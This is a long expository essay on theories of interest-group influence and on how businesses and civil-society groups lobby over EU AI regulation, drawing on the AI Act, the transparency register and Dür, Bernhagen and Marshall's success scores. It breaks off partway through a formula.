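# Business and civil society in lobbying over AI regulation: what theories of interest-group influence predict and what has happened

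## Interest groups and how the European Union makes law

Interest groups are organisations that try to shape public policy, or lobby, without seeking office themselves. The European Union (EU) attracts a great deal of lobbying because its laws bind companies and governments in 27 countries. Companies have far more resources for lobbying than groups that speak for the general public. Meta alone declares more than €10 million a year for lobbying the EU, according to LobbyControl (2026), a German group that campaigns for tighter lobbying rules. But Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that businesses lost ground in EU legislation more often than citizen groups did. Political scientists disagree about why this happens despite businesses' greater resources. The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies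 build the most capable systems, and those systems affect almost everyone else.

A business interest is a company or business association that lobbies. A citizen group lobbies for a cause unrelated to its members' jobs, such as consumer protection, privacy or safety. Civil society includes citizen groups, trade unions, charities and other non-profit organisations outside government. A union that wants limits on AI in its members' workplaces is therefore part of civil society but not a citizen group.

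Business and civil society usually have different stakes in a law. A new testing duty may add months of work to every model an AI developer makes, and it falls on only a few companies. Political scientists call this a concentrated interest. The duty protects hundreds of millions of people, but each has a small or uncertain stake, so theirs is a diffuse interest. A company with a concentrated interest will pay someone to follow a draft law line by line, but before anyone can do this for the public, somebody has to found a group and raise money for it.

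Lobbying resources are the money, staff, expertise and contacts that a group can use to affect policy. A group may have some of these and lack others. The Commission officials whom Dür and colleagues interviewed rated the technical knowledge of both the typical business group and the typical citizen group as "high". But the interviewers asked only about groups that were prominent in the debate, and a citizen group without expertise would rarely have become prominent.

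### Access, success and influence

Much of the disagreement about lobbying comes from confusing access (being heard), success (getting an outcome one wanted) and influence (causing that outcome). A dispute over tyre noise, studied by Dür and colleagues, shows the difference. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tightening of the existing limits, while environmental groups wanted a maximum of 71 decibels for all car tyres. The final law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels, depending on the width of the tyre. The Commission official familiar with the proposal judged this result to be three quarters of the way from the manufacturers' position to that of the environmental groups.

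If a tyre maker had met that official ten times, it would have had plenty of access and still lost. The environmental groups had success, but it is harder to tell whether they had influence, because the Commission and the European Parliament also favoured stricter limits and might have settled on the same numbers even if no group had lobbied. Dür and colleagues measure success, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out luck in any single case. They count gains and losses from the reversion point, the policy that applies if lawmakers fail to agree. For tyres that was the old noise limit, so the manufacturers lost even though the outcome fell short of what the environmental groups had asked for.

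### From consultation to proposal

An EU law begins in the European Commission, the EU's executive, which alone may propose most legislation. Officials in one of its departments work out what the law should do, usually after a call for evidence or a public consultation. Anyone may reply, and the Commission publishes the replies. In early 2026, for instance, the Commission asked how it should make rules in future and received 288 submissions. By its count, 100 came from business associations, 22 from companies, 65 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 12 from trade unions.

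The less visible lobbying at this stage happens in meetings with the officials who write the draft and in the expert groups that advise them. Outsiders can find out that many of these meetings took place, but they do not normally see the Commission's internal drafts. A group that learns early what a draft contains can therefore object before anyone has defended the text in public.

The Commission sometimes skips open consultation. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, cites a November 2025 finding by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had breached good administration by preparing a deregulation package, Omnibus I, without an impact assessment or consultation, on grounds of urgency. A legal critique on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional scholarship, warned that new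 working methods the Commission set out in April 2026 could turn consultation from a treaty obligation into something the Commission does at its discretion.

### Parliament and Council

The proposal then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national government ministers. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, which covers most EU policy, both must approve the same text.

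Parliament does most of its work in committees. One member, the rapporteur, leads on each proposal, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow it. Lobbyists concentrate on these people and often bring them drafted amendments. Kluger Rasmussen (2012), in *The Influence of Interest Groups in the European Parliament*, recalls a committee meeting at which members complained that a colleague had submitted an amendment that still carried the logo of the company that drafted it. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also have a reputation for being open to diffuse interests, although Kluger Rasmussen doubted that this reputation had survived Parliament's change from a debating forum into a full lawmaker. Committees meet in public and publish their amendments, so outsiders can follow much of this work.

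The committee also usually settles Parliament's position. In *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Del Monte (2025) counts 187 committee mandates for first-reading negotiations in the 2019–2024 term. Other members challenged 20 of these mandates in the full chamber, and every challenge failed.

Lobbying is harder to observe in the Council. National officials negotiate in working parties, and a law normally needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Lobbyists can therefore approach ministries in the capitals as well as national delegations in Brussels, which suits a company with offices in many countries better than a small NGO with one. Governments have promised little openness about these contacts. According to a 2024 European Court of Auditors review of EU lobbying rules, they agreed that their ambassadors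 would meet only registered lobbyists and publish the meetings, but this commitment applies only while their country chairs the Council and in the six months before.

### Trilogues and the vote

Parliament and Council usually settle their differences in trilogues, closed meetings between their negotiators in which the Commission also takes part, rather than by passing a text back and forth. Del Monte reports 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term. Of the 415 laws that went through the ordinary procedure in those years, 297 involved at least one. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, the shadow rapporteurs may join it, and staff meet separately on technical points. The negotiators and staff work from a four-column document. Three columns show the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the fourth shows the compromise as it develops.

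Lobbyists cannot attend trilogues, the negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, so they try to influence the people who do. For that they need to know the compromise text under discussion, which appears in the fourth column of the negotiating document. ClientEarth's *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing from an environmental law charity, reports that the public gets only the opening positions, the final deal and, in between, the rapporteur's spoken reports to the committee. ClientEarth argues that this helps industry, because well-connected groups obtain the documents informally. That is plausible but hard to test, since leaks leave no public record.

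The EU's courts have ruled that people may request four-column documents during negotiations, but answers to requests about the talks can come too late. ClientEarth asked the Council on 30 January 2024 for the dates and agendas of the trilogues on a packaging law, and the Council answered on 13 March, nine days after the negotiators had reached a deal. Emilio De Capitani, who won the leading court case on the subject in 2018, now files one request after another. In answer to his 27th since March 2023, the European Parliament (2026) identified documents from meetings held between 24 April and 9 June of that year. The Parliament puts the papers it releases on its public register, so a persistent reader can follow the talks with some delay.

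Once the negotiators agree, the committee, the full Parliament and the Council vote. MEPs can still propose changes, but adopting any would reopen negotiations with the Council, so they have a strong reason to accept the whole package. National governments have been less reluctant to reopen a deal, so a business that loses in trilogue can still lobby them before the Council votes. According to ClientEarth, Germany and Italy turned against a trilogue deal on companies' duties to check their supply chains in February 2024, and the final directive covered far fewer companies than the negotiators had agreed.

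### After the vote

A finished law often leaves its hardest questions open, such as what it means for companies to manage a risk "appropriately". The Commission can address these questions in further binding acts, where the law empowers it to adopt them, and in guidelines that explain how it interprets the law. It can also invite companies and other groups to help draw up a code of practice, which companies may sign and follow to show that they comply.

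Technical standards come from outside the EU institutions. The Commission asks European standards bodies, which are private associations of national standards institutes, to turn legal duties into detailed specifications. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to obey the law. Committees of experts write the standards, and many of these experts work for companies, which can pay for the years of meetings involved. Outsiders usually see a draft only when the national institutes put it out for comment, and no parliament votes on the text.

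Dür and colleagues studied only the period between the Commission's proposal and the law's adoption. Their finding that business often loses therefore excludes any topic that companies kept off the agenda beforehand and anything they won back afterwards in guidelines, codes and standards.

### The transparency register

The main public source on who lobbies the EU is the transparency register, an online database that the Commission and Parliament opened in 2011 and the Council joined in 2021. Its founding text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), defines lobbying broadly, as any activity meant to influence how the EU makes or carries out policy. Registration is voluntary in law. The three institutions make it a condition for certain kinds of contact, and Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public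 Affairs*, a presentation by officials who run the register, set out how far each one goes:

| Institution | Who may meet only registered lobbyists | What officials must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Commissioners, their personal staff and all managers | Meetings, with minutes, within two weeks |
| Parliament | Managers, from head of unit upwards; for MEPs it is only a recommendation | MEPs' scheduled meetings on parliamentary business |
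| Council secretariat | The secretary-general and directors-general | No general duty |

Lobbyists also need to register to obtain an access pass to Parliament or to speak at events on its premises.

The Commission widened its rules on disclosing meetings in December 2024, and the data have improved a great deal since. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*, an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found 17,269 organisations on the register in April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and NGOs 27%. NGOs took part in only 16% of the 27,523 meetings that Commission officials had logged since December 2024, and 500 organisations accounted for nearly half of all meetings. These figures measure access, not whether organisations got what they asked for. Access to Parliament is harder to measure because MEPs often log lobbyists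 under names that don't match the register.

Much lobbying does not appear in the register. The Court of Auditors pointed out that chance encounters, emails and unscheduled telephone calls do not count as meetings. The 2021 agreement also exempts answers to a direct request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. This exemption matters in a technical field, where officials may first ask the company that built a product. Enforcement is also light. The register's staff can remove an organisation and bar it for up to two years, but they cannot fine it. Between 2019 and 2022 they removed an average of 990 organisations a year, nearly all for failed data checks or late updates. Only six removals in that period followed a complaint and an investigation.

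The amounts in the money column are not directly comparable. Companies and business associations declare an estimate of their lobbying spending, while organisations that do not represent commercial interests declare their total budget, which may include research, legal aid or field work. Comparing the two therefore overstates NGOs' lobbying resources. Lobbying spending is also declared in brackets, and the top one is "€10 million or more", so Meta's figure is a minimum. Registrants choose their own category. The Court of Auditors found that 1,207 of 3,529 NGOs had declared that they represented their own or their members' interests, and so did not have to name their funders.

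### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, Parliament and Council reached a deal in trilogue in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The AI omnibus, an amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that has been in force since July 2026, delayed some of these duties. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed, and most other uses face almost no duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a policy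 for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These last duties are AI safety rules, meant to prevent severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a loss of human control, whatever product the model ends up in. The rules on hiring or lending instead protect people's rights in a particular use. A rejected job applicant can turn to an existing trade union or anti-discrimination group, whereas AI safety rules protect nearly the whole population, few of whom belong to any organisation that lobbies on AI safety.

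## The view that business dominates because it has more to lobby with

Several theories support the view that business dominates lawmaking, and American scholars developed most of them between 1960 and 1980. They describe different advantages that business has, and only some depend on paying lobbyists.

### Why companies organise and the public does not

The economist Mancur Olson asked why people who share an interest so often fail to act on it. Suppose a new rule would cost five firms €100 million each and save 400 million people €5 each. The firms would lose €500 million and the public would gain €2 billion. Suppose also that a €10 million lobbying campaign could raise or lower the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Lowering it by that much would be worth €20 million to each firm, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign alone.

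An equally effective campaign in favour of the rule would be worth €400 million to the public, and 2.5 cents from each person would pay for it. But nobody has a selfish reason to contribute. Someone who gave €5 would cover one two-millionth of the campaign's cost and raise her own expected saving by about half a millionth of a euro. She would also enjoy the saving if other people paid and she did not. The problem remains even if all 400 million people agree that they want the rule.

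*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) uses this arithmetic to classify groups. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone, as each of the five firms does. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members that they notice whether the others contribute, so they may reach a deal. In a "latent" group, such as the 400 million people, nobody notices whether any one person contributes. A larger group also costs more to organise, because somebody has to find the members and get them to agree on who pays.

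Even small groups usually lobby less than would be best for the group as a whole. A firm that pays alone will stop once another euro of lobbying saves it less than a euro, even though that euro would also save its four competitors money. Where firms differ in size, the largest tends to pay most of the cost and the others benefit, so one company's large lobbying budget may serve a whole industry.

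Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that people join them to get something that only members receive, which he called a selective incentive, and that lobbying is a by-product. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and for help with malpractice suits, and their membership supported a powerful lobby. A consumer organisation that sells product tests to subscribers can fund its lobbying in much the same way.

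Olson's theory predicts that particular industries will win on matters that especially concern them, but it gives business no special advantage on broad national questions. An industry usually contains few firms, while the business community as a whole is a large latent group. Olson judged that the main American business federations were no more powerful than organised labour or the doctors. He also thought that his theory fitted economic groups better than groups with a cause. People who give to a cause may not be calculating their own return. Those who are may still give if they expect an immeasurably large benefit, because even a tiny share of it can outweigh what they give. The theory can explain why citizen groups are scarce, but it is little help in predicting how the existing ones will fare.

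### Who takes part

Many American political scientists of the 1950s were pluralists, who held that many competing groups share influence and that none wins on every issue. They expected that if an industry went too far, those it harmed would organise and push back. E. E. Schattschneider objected in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that in the pluralists' heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". Most people, he argued, belong to no group that could push back.

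His evidence was largely a count of who had organised, and Olson repeats some of the figures. In an index of Washington lobbying from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Many business groups were tiny, as Olson's theory predicts: 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. By contrast, only about 6% of American drivers belonged to the American Automobile Association. According to Boston College, Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady later assembled much fuller evidence of the same class bias in *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012).

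Such counts are good evidence of participation but weaker evidence of results, since fifty trade associations that ask for the same thing may achieve no more than one.

### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took the criticism further in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Pluralists had studied power by picking disputed decisions and recording who won. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that this method misses the power to stop a dispute from arising. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then keeps quiet, perhaps because he expects no support or fears that colleagues will think him disloyal. A researcher who read the minutes would find no conflict and might conclude that everyone was content.

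Bachrach and Baratz called this kind of outcome a nondecision. If AI companies convinced officials early on that a licensing scheme for advanced models was unworkable, the Commission would never propose one. A study that starts from the published proposal, like the one by Dür and colleagues, would not count this as a win for business.

It is much harder to show that a nondecision has happened. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique in the same journal, criticized Bachrach and Baratz for not separating covert control from a general bias in how institutions work, and argued that their approach did not help empirical research. An issue can also be missing from the agenda because few people care about it.

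Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing similar places. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against its dirty air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of Gary's delay to the dominance of one employer, US Steel, which had hardly needed to campaign because local politicians anticipated its reaction.

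### Power without lobbying

Charles Lindblom, who had earlier been a leading pluralist, developed this kind of dependence into a general theory in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide where to invest, whom to hire and what to build. Voters punish governments for unemployment, but governments cannot order companies to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. A minister who expects a rule to drive jobs abroad may therefore weaken it even if no lobbyist asks. Political scientists call this influence structural power.

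The strength of structural power depends on how easily a company can go elsewhere. An AI developer that left the EU would give up a market of about 450 million people, so a threat to withdraw completely is expensive to carry out. Delaying a product or building a data centre in another region costs much less. Structural power also depends on what officials believe. If they overestimate the risk that investment will leave, companies gain more influence than their real alternatives justify. This gives companies a reason to lobby about their own importance, which makes it difficult in practice to distinguish structural power from lobbying.

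### Regulation that suits the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, an industry can offer politicians votes and money, and the state can pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after him, Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers would outbid unorganised consumers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on the article, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, though the phrase has become attached to his argument. It now usually means regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense, whether the rules are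 too strict for newcomers or too weak for everyone.

Stigler's argument implies that an established company may want strict regulation if its rivals would find it harder to comply with. This differs from the usual complaint that companies water rules down. A large AI developer that already tests its models thoroughly, for example, might welcome a legal duty to test, because a start-up would have to build a testing team from nothing.

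*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, summarises a more moderate version from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist. American drug rules require companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective. This may be good for patients, but large companies can afford the trials far more easily than small ones. The bank safety rules that followed the financial crisis likewise led many smaller banks to close. An AI safety rule could also favour the biggest developers and still protect the public.

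Stigler also overstated how often industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, as a ProMarket article on his theory argues. Lawmakers often impose rules that industries oppose. The EU, for example, tightened its noise limits for tyres even though tyre makers opposed any tightening.

### Expertise in exchange for access

Pieter Bouwen adapted the study of business power to Brussels in "Corporate Lobbying in the European Union" (2002). He described access as a trade in which the EU institutions, which have small staffs, give access to those who supply the information they need. The Commission, which drafts the laws, mainly needs technical expertise, which large individual companies are best placed to provide. Parliament wants to know what a whole sector needs across Europe, and European associations can tell it. Governments in the Council care most about what the sector needs in their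 own countries, so national associations have the most to offer them.

This gives large companies their greatest advantage at the drafting stage. The advantage should be unusually big in AI, because developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what data they used and what went wrong in internal tests. But academics and government institutes also test models, and the officials Dür and colleagues interviewed rated the expertise of prominent citizen groups as highly as that of business. Bouwen's theory also explains only access, and an official can use a company's facts to write a rule the company dislikes.

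### Korpi's power resources

The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi defined resources differently. In *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983), he described power resources as the means by which people can reward or punish one another. Owners have capital, which they can easily concentrate and move. Workers have their labour, which gives each of them little power alone but a great deal if they join unions and elect a party that represents them. Korpi argued that organised labour can offset much of capital's advantage, and that it did so more in Sweden than in the United States, which helps explain why Sweden built a larger welfare state.

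Researchers who study lobbying usually define resources more narrowly, as the staff, budget or contacts that one organisation can devote to influencing policy. Korpi's resources belong to whole classes, take decades to build and can have an effect without being used, as when an employer raises pay because it expects to lose a strike. A trade union federation with a small Brussels office may look weak by the narrower definition but could still be powerful in Korpi's sense if its members can stop production and parties close to it sit in several governments.

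If unions won protection for workers against AI systems while spending little on lobbying, Korpi's theory could explain it better than a comparison of budgets. The theory explains less about AI safety rules, because the people a dangerous model might harm have no common employer and cannot withdraw their labour from its developer. If employers came to need fewer workers, AI could also weaken the resource that Korpi's argument depends on.

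### What these theories predict for AI rules

Taken together, the theories suggest where to look for business influence on AI law:

- Developers should fight hardest against duties that fall on only a few of them (Olson).
- Some strict options should disappear before the Commission publishes a proposal (Bachrach and Baratz).
- Companies should do best where the text is most technical and officials most need their help (Bouwen).
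- Governments should soften rules when they worry about losing investment, even without much lobbying (Lindblom).
- The largest developers should accept or even support rules that burden their rivals more (Stigler).

The first and last of these can conflict. A critic who counts weak rules as a victory for business, and strict rules as a victory for the biggest businesses, will never find a case where business lost. A fair test of the theories has to compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

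### How researchers have applied the view to AI

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, asked experts how the industry tries to shape American policy on general-purpose AI. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, mostly with researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but also one with a current congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. They did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of ways to influence policy, let them add others, and asked which mattered most at the time.

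In 15 of the interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, which includes persuading politicians that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. In nine, experts mentioned information management, in which companies disclose what helps them and withhold the rest. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to have fights in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone arguing with them. These answers fit Bachrach and Baratz's focus on the agenda and Bouwen's on expertise.

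The interviews fit Stigler's theory less well. Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, and they discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors in only three interviews. One of those interviewees said that the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees also did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion.

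Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They used a literature review and ten months of weekly discussions to list 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 of which they drew at random from a set that experts had collected on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits.

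The researchers found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and cases where companies broke existing laws or interpreted them in contentious ways. In 49 articles, the researchers found an argument they considered a justification for capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read and how it coded them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly the same ones for 44 and none in common for 35. The categories also build in a judgement. A claim that a rule will slow innovation may be self-serving, sincere, correct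 or all three, and the coding does not establish which.

Both studies describe how companies try to influence policy, but neither can show how much those attempts changed it. Wei and colleagues collected informed opinions, mostly from people who work outside the industry, when no country they covered was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues counted reported conduct. Neither team compared rules that companies lobbied against with similar rules that they left alone, or traced how a text changed during lobbying. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show effects on regulation, although they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team says it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, but that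 the former "certainly seems to hint at the latter". Without evidence of what happened to the rules, attempts at capture are weak evidence that citizens lost power.

### Whether more resources bring more influence

It is fairly safe to infer that groups with more resources get more access. Organisations need staff to request meetings and prepare for them, and NGOs account for a much smaller share of the Commission's meetings than of the entries on the transparency register.

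Turning access into influence is harder. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power*, describe a campaign to abolish a 3% American tax on telephone services. Telecommunications companies hated the tax because it was costly to collect and annoyed their customers. Repeal seemed to have everything in its favour, but it failed to pass. This is only one case, and it concerns companies that wanted to change an existing law. Blocking a new law is often easier, because opponents need to win at only one stage of the process, while supporters must win at every stage. Lobbying resources could therefore help an AI company more when it wants to stop a new legal duty than when it wants to remove an existing one.

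Companies also spend against one another. A firm that builds AI models and a bank that uses them may both want light regulation, but each would prefer that the other bear whatever duties remain. Two well-funded lobbies on opposing sides can cancel each other out. Influence should therefore depend on the balance of resources between the two sides of a particular dispute, which a total for "business" doesn't show.

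A more awkward problem is that companies choose where to spend. Suppose a company opposes two proposals. If nobody lobbied, one would have a 10% chance of becoming law and the other 80%. The company spends €100,000 on the first, which makes no difference, and €5 million on the second, which cuts its chance of passing to 60%. The company will probably still lose on the second proposal, where it spent fifty times as much. Someone comparing spending with results across many such cases might conclude that lobbying is useless or even backfires, although here it made the second proposal a quarter less likely to pass.

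The same objection weakens some arguments on the other side. The finding that business often loses in EU legislation does not prove that its lobbying has little effect, because companies might have lost by more without it. Meta's large lobbying budget also does not show how powerful the company is. Meta may spend so much because it has a lot of influence to maintain, or because EU laws threaten its business in many places.

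Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing groups that lobbied on the same proposal, since they all faced the same prospects at the start, or by following a single clause from draft to draft. But neither method measures structural power. If Lindblom is right, the companies that governments most fear losing have the least need to lobby, so some of the most powerful may spend little on it.

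## The view that citizen groups often win in EU legislation

Pluralists accepted that companies have more money than their critics, but argued that powerful groups provoke opposition and that lawmakers often have their own reasons to side with the opponents. Studies of the EU have found more support for the claim about lawmakers than for the claim about provoking opposition.

### Pluralism and countervailing power

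David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that people organise when something disturbs their lives. If a new factory pollutes a river, residents downstream who never thought of themselves as a group may form one. Truman thought these "potential groups" had some influence even before they formed, because politicians try not to provoke them. Olson later cast doubt on whether such groups would form, since each resident has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

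The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about markets in *American Capitalism* (1952). Where a few large companies dominate one side of a market, he expected strong organisations to form on the other side, and he called their strength countervailing power. Steelworkers formed a large union, for example, and retail chains grew big enough to bargain with manufacturers. Galbraith thought governments often had to help the weaker side, as American law had helped unions in the 1930s.

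For *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl followed decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who got proposals adopted or stopped. He found that few people had much influence in more than one of these areas. One reason he gave was that most people use only a little of the time, money and votes they could put into politics, so a group that becomes angry can quickly become stronger by using more of them. Bachrach and Baratz criticised his method of studying decisions.

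### Why the Commission favours groups that want new rules

Dür and colleagues offer an explanation for the EU that depends less on public anger. They argue that the Commission wants a steady flow of new laws because its departments compete for staff and money, and those that produce a lot of legislation have a stronger claim to both. New laws also give the Commission as a whole more to do. But it has little money to hand out except in agriculture, and the EU had removed many of the barriers to trade between its members by the early 1990s. That leaves regulation, such as rules to protect consumers, workers or the environment.

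A failed proposal damages the Commission's reputation, so officials gauge support for a measure before proposing it. As a result, most proposals pass. Of the 125 that the Commission introduced in 2008, lawmakers had completed 108 by the time Dür and colleagues wrote, and only eight had failed.

Companies mostly prefer the looser rules they already have, while citizen groups want high standards across Europe. Citizen groups therefore tend to be on the same side as the Commission when it proposes a law, and often on the same side as Parliament. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall write that business often lacks such a "natural ally". Business can limit its losses but can rarely stop a law. In the United States, by contrast, most attempts to change policy fail, which favours whoever defends the status quo.

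The argument does not assume that the Commission dislikes companies. In the 1980s and early 1990s, large companies were among its main allies in creating the single market, which benefited them greatly. They went on the defensive when the EU turned from opening markets to regulating them.

Dür and colleagues derived three predictions. Business should do worse than citizen groups on average. It should do better where there is little conflict among groups, because companies are good at settling matters quietly. It should also do better where Parliament has only a limited role, because companies then have fewer lawmakers to win over, and most of these are ministers and officials, who tend to have closer contacts with companies than with citizen groups.

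### How the study worked

The researchers drew a random sample of 125 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, but could not complete interviews for 55 of them, either because nobody had lobbied or because the officials responsible refused to take part or could not be found. For the remaining 70, they held 95 interviews with Commission officials, averaging 70 minutes each.

They asked each official to name up to three issues on which groups had disagreed, which gave 112 issues. For each issue, the official placed the two most opposed groups at 0 and 100 on a scale, then added the other groups, the Commission, Parliament, the Council, the final outcome and the reversion point.

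This produced positions for 1,043 lobbying actors, 651 of them businesses or business associations. Organisations were counted once for each issue on which they lobbied, so the total represents 461 different organisations. Dür and colleagues also looked for industry groups posing as citizen groups. They reclassified a few, all from extractive industries such as mining, including two whose membership the policymakers had not known.

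Because the study relied on officials' memories, the researchers compared 251 of the positions with what groups had written in public consultations. The two sources agreed closely (0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), which is good evidence that the officials knew what each group wanted. The comparison did not test where the officials placed the outcome and the reversion point, and the results depend just as much on those placements.

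### The success score

Dür and colleagues gave each actor a score on each issue:

success = |ideal point − reversion point| − |ideal point − outcome|

The ideal point is the policy the actor wanted, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of a distance counts. The first distance is how far policy would have been from the ideal point without a new law, and the second is how far it was under the new law. A score is positive if the law moved policy closer to what the actor wanted and negative if it moved policy further away. In the tyre noise dispute, the manufacturers score 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups score 100 − 25 = +75.

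The median positions across all the issues show the method most clearly. On a scale where higher numbers mean more regulation, the median reversion point was 0 and the median outcome was 50.

| Actor | Median ideal point | Distance from reversion point | Distance from outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 27 | 27 | 23 | +4 |
| Council | 38 | 38 | 12 | +26 |
| Commission | 70 | 70 | 20 | +50 |
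| Parliament | 90 | 90 | 40 | +50 |
| Citizen groups | 100 | 100 | 50 | +50 |

The typical business ended up 23 points from its goal, closer than the typical citizen group at 50. But the business gained much less, because it would have been only 27 points away if nothing had passed. In effect, an actor gains only if it wanted at least half of the change that took place. Every actor that wanted at least as much change as the law brought gets the same score, so the Commission, Parliament and citizen groups all score 50, although they wanted different things.

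### What the study found

Business scored −1.82 on average and citizen groups scored 25.16. The business average is lower than the +4 in the table partly because 36% of business actors wanted exactly the reversion point, so they lost whenever policy moved. Dür and colleagues also counted winners and losers, leaving out changes of five points or less. They found that 39% of business actors won and 44% lost, while 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost.

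The averages also varied with the amount of conflict and with Parliament's role:

| Type of issue | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| High conflict among groups | −8.65 | 28.13 |
| Low conflict among groups | 9.57 | 15.76 |
| Parliament as full lawmaker | −2.64 | 30.78 |
| Parliament only consulted | 23.59 | 14.05 |

All three predictions therefore held. The figures for Parliament's role are somewhat uncertain, because the accepted manuscript counts 89 issues under the ordinary procedure and 33 under others, which add up to 122 rather than 112.

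Business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups in a statistical model that controlled for factors such as the level of conflict, media attention, a group's technical knowledge and its distance from the Commission's position. Without such controls, a comparison of averages could mislead if business and citizen groups lobbied on different kinds of issue. When the model let the gap vary with conflict, business did at least as well as citizen groups on issues where groups roughly agreed, but scored about 19 points lower at the average level of conflict.

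Some results fit poorly with theories that stress resources. Actors did no better when more groups were on their side. Staff numbers, available for about half the groups, also made no clear difference, and the citizen groups in the sample employed more people than the business associations did. Individual companies did about as badly as business associations.

Division among companies also does not explain why business lost. Dahl argued in 1958 that a group's effectiveness depends on its potential for unity as well as for control, but business trailed citizen groups by more where companies broadly agreed with one another (29 points) than where they did not (21 points). Serious conflict within business was also fairly rare, occurring on 16 of the 98 issues where companies lobbied.

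Business averaged 7.74 on the 39 issues where no citizen group was active. In the accepted manuscript, Dür and colleagues compare this with −7.31 for "the full sample", but elsewhere they report a full-sample average of −1.82. The −7.31 may be the average for issues on which citizen groups did lobby. Business did better without citizen groups whichever figure is used. Penn State describes a similar pattern in American research by Marie Hojnacki and colleagues, in which unopposed business groups had succeeded 89% of the time after four years.

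Dür and colleagues take the result for the 39 issues as a sign that citizen groups' lobbying offsets that of business. That may be right, but citizen groups choose which issues to lobby on. If they mostly join disputes about strict new rules, business would do worse on those issues even if the groups had no effect.

### Whether the score is fair to business

A company that wants to keep the status quo can score at most 0, which it gets for defeating a proposal completely and would also get if nobody had proposed anything. A citizen group that wins everything it asks for can score 100. Since business mostly defends the status quo and citizen groups mostly ask for change, the scale favours citizen groups.

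The study addresses this objection by repeating the analysis without any group that wanted the reversion point, and the findings did not change. This is only a partial answer, because a company at 10 on the scale still can't gain more than 10 points.

They also tried a second measure, which gives more credit for ending up close to the outcome:

alternative success = (success + 100) ÷ (|ideal point − outcome| + 100)

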